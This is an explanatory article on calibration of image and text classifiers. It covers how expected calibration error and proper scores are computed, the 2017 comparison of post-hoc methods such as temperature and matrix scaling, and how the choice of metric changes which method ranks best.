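# Calibration benchmarks for text and image models: how datasets, model families and error metrics decide the result

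## What calibration is and how expected calibration error is computed

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into animal species or film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Most classifiers output a probability for every category as well as a choice. Calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier is calibrated, about eighty of every hundred predictions with a probability of 0.8 are correct.

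The idea comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, reproduce a 1920 table that groups 123 forecasts by the stated chance of rain. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were slightly too low. The paper also gives a practical reason to want calibrated probabilities. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed case, the best policy is to act only above a probability of 0.8, and this threshold needs no further tuning when the probabilities are calibrated. Otherwise, somebody has to find the right threshold from data, and do so again whenever the relative harm of the two errors changes.

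Many classifiers are badly calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) drew wide attention to the problem in neural networks. Researchers have since proposed dozens of corrections and compared them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of datasets and trained models. Lane (2025) counts 82 major calibration metrics in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, but most papers report expected calibration error (ECE). Which correction works best depends a good deal on the datasets, the models and the metric, and understanding why requires knowing exactly what ECE computes.

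### From logits to confidence

Take a neural network that reads a patient's record and chooses between influenza, pneumonia and tuberculosis. Its last layer produces one unbounded number per disease, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here influenza, and the confidence is that probability, 0.70. Softmax makes the outputs positive and add up to one, but it doesn't make the 0.70 match the share of such patients who have influenza.

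### Top-label, classwise and full calibration

With more than two classes, "the probabilities match the frequencies" can mean several things.

Top-label calibration looks only at the confidence. Among all patients whose diagnosis carries confidence 0.7, whatever the disease, 70% must have the disease the model chose. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class and $\hat{P}$ for its confidence,

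$$P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Classwise calibration applies to the predicted probability of each disease separately, whether or not that disease was the model's top choice. Among all patients to whom the model assigns a 0.2 probability of pneumonia, 20% must have pneumonia. Full calibration applies to the whole vector of probabilities. Among patients who received exactly (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the three diseases must occur in 70%, 20% and 10% of cases, respectively.

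A model can pass the first two tests and fail the last. Suppose the network sees 400 patients and outputs only four different vectors, each for 100 of them:

| Probabilities (influenza, pneumonia, tuberculosis) | Patients who have influenza | Pneumonia | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

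Influenza is always the top label, and its predicted probability matches its frequency in every row, so top-label calibration holds. Classwise calibration also holds, because 20 of the 200 patients given a 0.1 probability of tuberculosis have it, and the other values match in the same way. But no row has the right proportions across all three diseases. A doctor deciding whom to isolate for tuberculosis would treat patients in the first and third rows alike, because both rows have a predicted probability of 10%, although the true rates are 20% and zero.

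Top-label calibration is also called "confidence calibration", and Lane lists "joint", "canonical" and "strong" as synonyms for full calibration. Full calibration implies both top-label and classwise calibration. Classwise calibration usually accompanies top-label calibration, but not always. Silva Filho and colleagues construct 40 predictions that are perfectly classwise calibrated, yet the 20 with confidence 0.4 are right only 35% of the time. This can happen because the classwise check pools every case in which a given class received 0.4, while the top-label check keeps only those in which 0.4 was the highest value.

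With two classes, classwise and full calibration are equivalent, because the second probability is one minus the first. Top-label calibration is still weaker, because overconfidence in predictions of one class can cancel underconfidence in predictions of the other.

A decision-maker would want full calibration, but it is the hardest kind to check. Testing it directly requires many cases with nearly the same probability vector, and with hundreds of classes almost no two vectors are close. Most benchmarks therefore measure calibration for the top label, and some measure it for each class separately.

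### The reliability diagram

Even for the top label alone, two predictions rarely have exactly the same confidence, so there are too few predictions at any single value, such as 0.83, to estimate accuracy there. The standard solution is to group predictions into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots one point or bar per bin, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy, the share of correct predictions, on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal, apart from sampling noise. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

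Some authors plot each point in a reliability diagram at the centre of its bin instead of at the bin's mean confidence. Silva Filho and colleagues show that this can shift a perfectly calibrated model off the diagonal by up to half a bin's width. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram also doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds. A large gap may come from only three predictions out of ten thousand, so careful authors print a histogram of confidences beside the diagram.

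### The ECE formula

ECE condenses the diagram into one number. The quantity it aims at is the true calibration error, the average distance between confidence and accuracy over the whole data distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid \hat{P}) - \hat{P}\right|\,\right]$$

Computing this from a finite test set is impossible because it requires the accuracy at every confidence value. ECE estimates it from $n$ test predictions as follows.

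1. Divide the predictions into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence.
2. In each bin, compute the accuracy $\text{acc}(B_m)$ and the mean confidence $\text{conf}(B_m)$.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two.
4. Average the differences, weighting each bin by the share of predictions it holds.

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

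Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same length, such as 0.9 to 1.0. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions, so they are narrow where confidence values are dense and wide where they are sparse. If a network is nearly always more than 90% confident, almost all its predictions fall into the top bin of ten equal-width bins, while ten equal-mass bins would divide those predictions into narrower ranges. The choice of binning can change the calculated calibration error.

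The usual citation for expected calibration error is Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, although the same researchers had defined it in a 2014 preprint, *Binary Classifier Calibration*. They divided predictions for yes-or-no outcomes into ten bins and, in each bin, compared the mean predicted probability of "yes" with the fraction of cases in which the answer was yes. In the version now in common use, Guo and colleagues applied the formula to the confidence and correctness of the top label, with equal-width bins. Classwise calibration error is the average of the original yes-or-no version computed for each class against the rest.

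These variants give different numbers on the same predictions. On a toy set of 30 predictions over three classes, with five bins, Silva Filho and colleagues obtain a top-label ECE of 0.212 and a classwise ECE of 0.179. They prefer to read the E as "estimated", which is fair because the number is computed from a sample and "expected" makes it sound more certain than it is.

### A worked example with 100 predictions

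Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. For 50 of them its confidence is 0.95, and 45 of those are right. For the other 50 its confidence is 0.55, and 30 are right.

Ten equal-width bins put the first group between 0.9 and 1.0 and the second between 0.5 and 0.6, and leave the other eight empty. Two equal-mass bins produce the same grouping. In the first group accuracy is 45/50 = 0.90, so the model is overconfident by 0.05. In the second it is 30/50 = 0.60, so the model is underconfident by 0.05. Each group holds half the predictions:

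$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times |0.90 - 0.95| + 0.5 \times |0.60 - 0.55| = 0.05$$

The absolute value keeps the two errors from cancelling only if they are in different bins. If all 100 predictions were in a single bin, its mean confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75, and the ECE would be zero.

A second model could make the same 100 choices, with the same 75 right and 25 wrong, but give each one a confidence of 0.75. Its ECE would be exactly 0 for any choice of bins, which is better than the first model's, but it would be less useful. The first model made 20 of its 25 mistakes at confidence 0.55. If a hospital sent every diagnosis with confidence below 0.7 to a specialist, the specialist would check those 20 mistakes with the first model and none with the second.

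A well-known objection to ECE is that a model can score perfectly without being useful. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of ten animal pictures, seven of which show cats. A model that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of 0, even though it has learned nothing about the pictures. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) applies the same objection to methods for repairing calibration, since the easiest repair is to discard a classifier's output and always predict the overall class frequencies.

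### Proper scores and their two parts

The remedy is to score each prediction against its outcome, with a rule that rewards honest probabilities. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In the example the event is "the prediction is right", so a correct prediction at 0.95 costs $(1-0.95)^2 = 0.0025$ and a wrong one costs $0.95^2 = 0.9025$. Over the 100 predictions,

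$$\frac{45 \times 0.0025 + 5 \times 0.9025 + 30 \times 0.2025 + 20 \times 0.3025}{100} = 0.1675.$$

The model that always outputs 0.75 has a Brier score of $0.75 \times 0.0625 + 0.25 \times 0.5625 = 0.1875$. Lower is better, so the Brier score ranks the two models sensibly.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Suppose a prediction has a 0.9 chance of being right and the forecaster reports $c$. The expected score, where lower is better, is $0.9(1-c)^2 + 0.1c^2 = (c - 0.9)^2 + 0.09$, which is smallest at $c = 0.9$. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. Its expected value is $0.9(1-c) + 0.1c = 0.9 - 0.8c$, which keeps falling as $c$ rises to 1, so the forecaster would get the best expected score by claiming certainty.

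Log loss, the other common proper score, is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. Most neural networks are trained to minimise it, under the name cross-entropy. It penalises confident mistakes far more severely than the Brier score does, and it becomes infinite if a single observed outcome was assigned probability zero. Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score for that reason.

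The expression $(c - 0.9)^2 + 0.09$ already has the two parts that every proper score has. The first is calibration error, the cost of the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. The second is refinement error, which remains once that gap is gone. For the Brier score, if group $g$ holds a share $w_g$ of the predictions, all with confidence $c_g$ and with accuracy $a_g$, then

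$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_g w_g (c_g - a_g)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\sum_g w_g\, a_g(1 - a_g)}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

In the example, the first sum is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ and the second is $0.5 \times 0.09 + 0.5 \times 0.24 = 0.165$. Refinement error is small when each group of predictions is nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Forecasters had long known this decomposition for the Brier score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended it to strictly proper scores in general, and from yes-or-no events to any finite number of outcomes.

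The table adds two more cases, each with 100 predictions. One is the first model with its confidences corrected to 0.90 and 0.60. The other is a more accurate model that is right 95 times but always has a confidence of 0.80.

| Model | ECE | Calibration part of Brier | Refinement part | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.95 or 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.165 | 0.1675 | 0.512 |
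| The same, corrected to 0.90 or 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.499 |
| Always 0.75, 75 right | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.562 |
| Always 0.80, 95 right | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.0475 | 0.07 | 0.292 |

The model in the last row has the worst calibration of the four but by far the best Brier score, because it is right much more often. A better Brier score therefore does not imply better calibration.

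The Brier score is more informative about calibration when comparing corrections to the same model. Berta and colleagues rely on a known result: a function applied to a classifier's output cannot lower its refinement error, because it can only keep or blur the distinctions the classifier made. If the Brier score falls after such a correction, calibration must have improved by more than any loss of refinement. This result also limits what a correction can achieve. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) stresses that when a classifier compresses a patient's record into a few probabilities, it can lose information that no later calibration restores and no calibration check reveals.

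Computing the Brier score requires no bins, but splitting it into its parts does, because few predictions in real data share the same value. Papers also scale the score differently. The original version sums the squared differences over all classes and ranges from 0 to 2, while others halve that sum or divide it by the number of classes, so Brier scores from two papers may not be comparable without rescaling.

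### The standard post-hoc methods

Post-hoc calibration adjusts a trained model's outputs without changing the model itself, using a function fitted on held-out data (labelled examples the model did not train on). The same few methods appear in nearly every comparison.

Platt scaling is for two classes. It takes the logit $z$ of the positive class and outputs $\sigma(az + b)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It fits $a$ and $b$ by minimising log loss on the held-out data. Because $b$ shifts every logit, Platt scaling can move a case from just below 0.5 to above it, which changes the predicted class.

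Temperature scaling divides all logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. The chosen $T$ is again the value that minimises log loss. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. With $T = 2$, the patient's 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The ranking of the classes never changes, so the diagnosis and the accuracy stay the same.

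Temperature scaling gains that safety by being less flexible. If the 100-prediction example came from a two-class problem, no single $T$ could correct both confidence levels, because lowering 0.95 to 0.90 would take a temperature of about 1.34 and raising 0.55 to 0.60 would take about 0.5.

Vector scaling loosens the constraint by giving each class its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling loosens it further by letting every new logit depend on all the old ones, through a full $K \times K$ matrix plus $K$ offsets. For three diseases, vector scaling fits 6 parameters and matrix scaling fits 12. For a thousand classes, they fit 2,000 and 1,001,000, and a held-out set of a few thousand examples is too small to estimate a million parameters reliably without strong regularization. Both methods can change the predicted class because they treat classes differently.

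Histogram binning sorts held-out predictions into bins and, instead of applying a formula, replaces every probability in a bin with the frequency observed there. On the 100 predictions above, it would replace 0.95 with 0.90 and 0.55 with 0.60. Isotonic regression also fits a step function, but it chooses the positions of the steps from the data and never gives a higher input a lower output. Both methods can map different probabilities to the same value, and losing those distinctions can raise refinement error.

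These two methods are for yes-or-no problems. With more classes, the usual practice is to fit one function per class against all the rest, then rescale the results to add up to one. This can change the predicted class. Suppose a patient has 0.48 for influenza and 0.42 for pneumonia. If the influenza function lowers 0.48 to 0.40 and the pneumonia function raises 0.42 to 0.45, the diagnosis changes to pneumonia. With two classes, the prediction also changes if recalibration moves a probability across 0.5. Of the methods here, only temperature scaling is guaranteed to keep the predicted class the same. A comparison that reports ECE without accuracy can therefore miss that a method lowered accuracy while improving calibration.

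Ranking these methods requires four choices. The first is the data, including whether it is images or text, the number of classes, and the number of held-out examples for fitting. The second is the set of models whose outputs need correcting, since a method suited to overconfident networks may do little for underconfident ones. The third is the notion of calibration, which can be top-label, classwise or full. The fourth is the estimator, which for ECE includes the number and type of bins. Guo and colleagues used top-label calibration and 15 equal-width bins, and many later papers kept both.

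## The 2017 comparison of calibration methods on image and text datasets

Most later work on post-hoc calibration starts from the comparison that Guo and colleagues at Cornell University published in 2017. They trained 15 image classifiers and 4 text classifiers and tried six corrections on each: histogram binning, isotonic regression, Bayesian Binning into Quantiles (BBQ), and temperature, vector and matrix scaling. BBQ, which Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht proposed in 2015, averages the outputs of many different sets of bins, with more weight on those that fit the held-out data well.

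### The datasets and the networks

| Dataset | Classes | Held-out examples for fitting | Test examples | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 200 | 2,897 | 2,897 | ResNet-50 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 4,020 | 4,020 | ResNet-50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 10,000 | Five, from LeNet-5 to ResNet-110 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | The same five designs |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | DenseNet-161, ResNet-152 |
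| Street View House Numbers (SVHN) | 10 | 6,000 | 26,032 | ResNet-152 |
| 20 News | 20 | 2,259 | 7,528 | Deep averaging network |
| Reuters | 8 | 1,097 | 2,189 | Deep averaging network |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, two classes | 2 | 872 | 1,821 | TreeLSTM |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, five classes | 5 | 1,101 | 2,210 | TreeLSTM |

The CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels. 20 News and Reuters contain news articles sorted by topic, and the Sentiment Treebank contains film reviews labelled by how favourable they are.

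All the image networks are convolutional, so they pass small learned filters across the picture. The number in a network's name is how many layers it has. LeNet-5 is a small design from 1998. ResNets add shortcuts that carry a signal past some layers, so that very deep networks can be trained. A variant with "stochastic depth" skips random layers during training. Wide ResNets have more filters per layer, and DenseNets pass each layer's output to many later layers.

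The text networks are much simpler than today's language models. A deep averaging network averages the vectors that represent an article's words, which discards word order, and feeds the result through a few ordinary layers. A TreeLSTM follows a sentence's grammatical structure to combine words into phrases and phrases into the full sentence.

### What the comparison found

The table shows ten of the 19 rows. The figures are top-label ECE in percent, computed with 15 equal-width bins. Bold marks the lowest value in each row.

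| Dataset and network | Uncalibrated | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram binning | Isotonic | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.81 | **0.54** |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | **1.26** | 1.32 | 25.49 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 5.46 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | 4.85 | **2.02** | 2.09 | 13.24 | 6.48 | 2.35 | 3.77 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 9.19 | **1.85** | 3.00 | 21.13 | 4.34 | 5.22 | 4.12 |
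| Cars, ResNet-50 | 4.30 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 10.50 | **1.74** | 4.29 | 1.84 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | **1.86** | 2.23 | no result | 4.36 | 4.77 | 3.56 |
| 20 News | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 | **3.60** | 5.52 | 4.98 |
| Reuters | 0.85 | 0.91 | **0.66** | 1.58 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 0.97 |
| Sentiment, two classes | 6.63 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 | **1.65** | 2.27 |
| Sentiment, five classes | 6.71 | 2.56 | 2.98 | 2.39 | 2.09 | **1.65** | 2.61 |

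Temperature scaling has the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image rows. Histogram binning has the lowest on Cars and SVHN, vector scaling on two of the CIFAR-100 networks, and BBQ on one CIFAR-10 network. In those five rows, the ECE of temperature scaling is at most 0.61 percentage points above the lowest. Guo and colleagues wrote that temperature scaling "outperforms all other methods on the vision tasks", which is true of the averages but not of every row. Its mean ECE over the 15 image rows is 1.28%, against 1.45% for vector scaling, 2.42% for histogram binning, 2.67% for BBQ and 3.14% for isotonic regression.

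Temperature scaling has only one parameter, yet it did surprisingly well against methods with hundreds. Guo and colleagues found a clue in the fitted vector scaling models, whose multipliers were nearly the same for every class, making them roughly equivalent to temperature scaling. They concluded that miscalibration in these networks is "intrinsically low dimensional", meaning that the logits are too large by about the same factor throughout, and extra parameters mostly fit noise. This conclusion applies to top-label calibration, which is what they measured.

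Temperature scaling is also fast. Finding the temperature takes a fraction of a second, while BBQ takes roughly a thousand times as long. The binning methods can also greatly reduce accuracy. On ImageNet with ResNet-152, histogram binning lowered ECE from 5.48% to 4.36% but raised the error rate from 22.3% to 48.1%. It bins each of the thousand classes separately, and with only 25 held-out images per class, each binning is based on very little data.

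### Why matrix scaling failed with many classes

Matrix scaling cut ResNet-110's ECE on CIFAR-10 from 4.60% to 1.00%. But on CIFAR-100, it raised the same architecture's ECE from 16.53% to 25.49% and its error rate from 27.8% to 38.8%.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 5,000 held-out images, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. Matrix scaling therefore fits 110 parameters on CIFAR-10, or about 45 images per parameter, and 10,100 on CIFAR-100, or about one image for every two parameters. With that many parameters, the matrix can fit accidental features of the 5,000 images and classify them almost perfectly and with high confidence. New images lack those features, so the corrected network is less accurate and more overconfident on them than the original network.

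The other rows fit this explanation. On Birds, matrix scaling fit 40,200 parameters to 2,897 held-out images, and ECE more than doubled. On ImageNet, with about a million parameters, the fitting procedure never converged. Even on 20 News, with only 420 parameters to fit to 2,259 articles, matrix scaling made the network's calibration slightly worse.

Guo and colleagues concluded that any calibration model with tens of thousands of parameters will overfit a small held-out set, even with regularization (a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values). Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, showed that this was too pessimistic. They penalized the off-diagonal entries of the matrix, which let one class's logit influence another's, and separately penalized the offsets, but left the diagonal entries unpenalized. They chose the strength of both penalties by cross-validation,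 fitting on part of the held-out data and checking on the rest.

With this change, matrix scaling reduced the ECE of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 from 18.48% to 2.74%. Temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE (2.38%) but a slightly higher log loss (1.092 against 1.074). So matrix scaling failed in 2017 because of the fitting procedure as well as the number of classes.

However, regularization does not make a very large matrix useful. *Intra Order-preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (2020), a paper on corrections that keep the ranking of the classes, includes a test of the same regularized method on ImageNet with ResNet-152. The method lowered ECE only from 6.54% to 5.67%, while temperature scaling lowered it to 2.08%.

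### How to read the four text rows

Temperature scaling does not have the lowest ECE in any of the four text rows. Guo and colleagues nevertheless wrote that it "performs comparably to other methods on the NLP datasets" (NLP is natural language processing), and the averages support them. Mean ECE over the four rows is 2.34% for histogram binning, 2.36% for temperature scaling, 2.49% for isotonic regression and 2.52% for vector scaling. Isotonic regression has the lowest ECE on both sentiment tasks but does badly on 20 News, so there is no obvious replacement for temperature scaling on text.

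Some of the differences also amount to only a few documents. Multiplying ECE by the number of test examples gives the gap between the actual number of correct answers and the number implied by the model's confidence, summed over the bins. On the two-class sentiment task, that total is about 30 reviews for isotonic regression and 34 for temperature scaling. On Reuters, it is about 19 articles before calibration, 14 after vector scaling and 20 after temperature scaling. A new test sample could easily reverse differences this small, though those on 20 News (38 articles) and five-class sentiment (20 reviews) are larger.

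On Reuters, vector scaling is the only method that lowers ECE, and histogram binning doubles it. The network is wrong on only about 3% of articles, so the 1,097 held-out articles should contain around 33 mistakes to learn a correction from. Guo and colleagues suggest that a network this well calibrated may not need correction, and that the data split or the choice of bins may have affected the result.

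Accuracy and log loss, both reported in their supplement, favour temperature scaling on text. Histogram binning has the lowest ECE on 20 News, but it raises the error rate there from 20.1% to 25.1%. Temperature scaling has a lower log loss than histogram binning, isotonic regression and BBQ on all four text tasks. On five-class sentiment, isotonic regression cuts ECE from 6.71% to 1.65% but raises log loss from 1.148 to 1.166. Part of the reason may be that log loss heavily penalises probabilities near zero, which step functions readily produce. ECE and log loss also conflict on images. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, BBQ has the lowest ECE of the six methods and the highest log loss, while matrix scaling has the highest ECE and the lowest log loss.

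"Comparable" is therefore a fair description of the text results, but it is much harder to say whether text itself explains how they differ from the image results. The text tasks have between 2 and 20 classes, small held-out sets and network designs that appear in none of the image rows, so comparing text with images also means comparing few classes with many.

The number of classes is a plausible explanation, based on results from Kull and colleagues. They compared temperature scaling with vector scaling, regularized matrix scaling and two versions of their own method, Dirichlet calibration, which applies a matrix to the logarithms of the probabilities. Both datasets contain only images, but temperature scaling had the lowest ECE for five of six networks on CIFAR-100 and for only one of six on CIFAR-10. With fewer classes, the more flexible methods had enough data per parameter to improve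 on a single temperature.

### The claim that larger networks are worse calibrated

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues investigated what had changed since then. They first compared two networks on CIFAR-100, LeNet-5, whose mean confidence is close to its accuracy, and ResNet-110, which is far more accurate but also far more overconfident.

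They then trained two sets of ResNets on CIFAR-100, one with 64 filters per layer and a varying number of layers, and the other with 14 layers and a varying number of filters per layer. Increasing depth or width tended to reduce classification error but raised ECE substantially. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

Two training choices also affected calibration. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers to make training easier, raised the ECE of a six-layer network. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the ECE of a ResNet-110, and calibration kept improving as the penalty increased past the value that gave the best accuracy.

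The 2017 paper traces overconfidence to the training objective. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still reduce its log loss on those images by becoming more confident, and a larger network can increase its confidence further. That extra confidence is unjustified on test images, where some predictions are wrong. Late in the training of a ResNet-110 with stochastic depth, test error fell from 29% to 27% while log loss on the same test images got worse, which is consistent with this explanation.

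Guo and colleagues said they could not claim causality, and their experiments on depth and width used one dataset and one family of networks. The networks Kull and colleagues trained two years later show how much the figures depend on the training run. The table compares uncalibrated networks on CIFAR-100.

| Network | ECE, Guo and colleagues | Error rate | ECE, Kull and colleagues | Error rate |
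|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 4.9% | 44.9% | 12.1% | 66.4% |
| DenseNet-40 | 10.4% | 26.5% | 21.2% | 30.0% |
| ResNet-110, stochastic depth | 12.7% | 24.9% | 15.9% | 27.2% |
| Wide ResNet-32 | 15.0% | 28.0% | 18.8% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-110 | 16.5% | 27.8% | 18.5% | 28.5% |

LeNet-5 is the best calibrated of the five networks in the second set, but with an ECE of 12.1% it is not well calibrated. On CIFAR-10 it had a higher ECE than ResNet-110, at 5.2% against 4.8%. DenseNet-40 went from the best calibrated of the four newer designs on CIFAR-10 to the worst in the second set. The claim "DenseNets are better calibrated than ResNets" would therefore have been true of one set of trained networks and false of the other. Some later families of image models reverse the relation between size and calibration.

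### How the image tasks became the default

Kull and colleagues followed the 2017 procedure for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They used 14 networks, training 11 themselves and obtaining 3 already trained, and tested no text networks. They released the networks' outputs. A post-hoc method needs only these outputs and the correct labels, so other researchers could then test a new method without training a network or handling images.

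Many later papers reused the released predictions. *Intra Order-preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (2020) took seven of these tasks and added seven on Cars, Birds and ImageNet. For the shared tasks, it copied the earlier results because the logits were the same. In *h-calibration*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) used all 14 tasks to compare their method with 20 earlier ones. They added one network of a newer type, a Swin Transformer trained on ImageNet. Swin is an image version of the Transformer, the design behind current language models. *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (2025) also takes its CIFAR logits from the same release. Berta and colleagues call the released predictions "ubiquitous".

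Researchers who use other networks still tend to keep the 2017 comparison's datasets and metric. *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) reports results for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with 15 equal-width bins. Its networks are mostly convolutional, with one vision transformer.

If two methods start from the same shared predictions, the difference between their results cannot come from one network being easier to calibrate than the other. Without shared predictions, this would be a serious concern, given how far apart the two DenseNets in the table above are. Results can also carry over between papers. The 2020 paper proposed a method that applies one flexible increasing function to every logit, and reported that it reduced ECE to 27% of the uncalibrated level on average. Five years later, Huang and colleagues obtained the same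 27% with their 15 tasks, after correcting an error in the original code.

Reuse also leaves less room for selective reporting. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021), which used a different public set of trained networks, points out that researchers who train their own networks might try many settings and use the test data to favour the ones that suit their method. But researchers can still adjust a method until it does well on the familiar 14 tasks.

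The main weakness is that few networks in the shared tasks behave differently from those of 2017. One exception is PNASNet-5, an ImageNet network that the 2020 paper found to be underconfident. Temperature scaling raised its ECE from 6.10% to 7.13%, but lowered ECE in the other 13 tasks. The average over all 14 still looks excellent, with ECE down to 42% of its original level, because nearly all the networks have the kind of error that a single temperature can reduce.

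The Swin Transformer result is another reason for caution. Huang and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced a version of classwise calibration error on ImageNet from 3.6% to 2.1% for ResNet-152, but raised it from 2.5% to 3.7% for the Swin Transformer. One such network among 15 has little effect on an average, but a benchmark made up mostly of transformers might have ranked the methods differently.

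Later work in this line included no text classifiers in Kull and colleagues' neural-network experiments, the 2020 paper, or Huang and colleagues' study. The evidence on text therefore still came only from the original comparison, which tested four networks of two old designs on fewer than 14,000 documents in total.

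## How the ranking of methods changes with the definition of error

Temperature scaling's reputation comes from one metric, top-label ECE with 15 equal-width bins. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) tests how the ranking of methods changes with the metric. It splits the definition of calibration error into five two-way choices, which combine into 32 metrics, and applies all 32 to the same predictions.

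### Five choices in the definition

A metric can use only the highest predicted probability, as ECE does, or all of them. With ten classes, ECE leaves out nine probabilities for each image, including the second-highest, which can be as high as 0.49. This matters most when a model is unsure. When Nixon and colleagues trained simple digit classifiers on data with a growing share of random labels, ECE left out more and more of the sizeable probabilities.

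A metric can also pool predictions from all classes or evaluate each class separately. Pooling puts cat and dog predictions with confidence 0.8 in the same bin, so overconfidence about dogs can cancel underconfidence about cats.

A calibration metric can use equal-width or equal-mass bins, and it can combine the gaps between accuracy and confidence with an L1 or L2 norm. The L1 norm, which ECE uses, averages the absolute gaps. The L2 norm takes the square root of the average squared gap, so large gaps count for more. With ten equally full bins, a gap of 0.02 in every bin and a gap of 0.2 in just one bin both give an L1 error of 0.02, but their L2 errors are 0.02 and 0.063.

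Finally, a metric can drop all probabilities below a threshold, such as 0.01.

One of the 32 combinations, static calibration error (SCE), uses every probability, keeps the classes apart and has equal-width bins:

$$\text{SCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_{mk}}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}(m,k)-\text{conf}(m,k)\right|$$

Here $n_{mk}$ is the number of test examples whose probability for class $k$ falls in bin $m$, $\text{conf}(m,k)$ is the mean of those probabilities, and $\text{acc}(m,k)$ is the share of those examples that belong to class $k$. Adaptive calibration error (ACE) replaces the bins with $R$ equal-mass ranges. Each range holds the same number of examples, so the weights become equal:

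$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left|\text{acc}(r,k)-\text{conf}(r,k)\right|$$

Like ordinary ECE, class-conditional ECE uses only the top probability. The only difference is that it separates the predictions by predicted class before binning them.

### Plain against per-class histogram binning

Nixon and colleagues used this single difference to compare two versions of histogram binning. The plain version bins the probabilities of all classes together, while the per-class version, used in the 2017 comparison, bins each class separately.

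| Dataset and metric | Uncalibrated | Plain binning | Per-class binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.0245 | **0.0070** | 0.0132 |
| CIFAR-10, class-conditional ECE | 0.0301 | 0.0212 | **0.0189** |
| ImageNet, ECE | 0.0669 | **0.0147** | 0.0831 |
| ImageNet, class-conditional ECE | 0.2237 | 0.1810 | **0.1561** |

The best method depends on the metric on both datasets. On ImageNet, per-class binning has a higher ECE than no calibration but the lowest class-conditional ECE of the three options. Plain binning reduces ECE by 78% but class-conditional ECE by only 19%.

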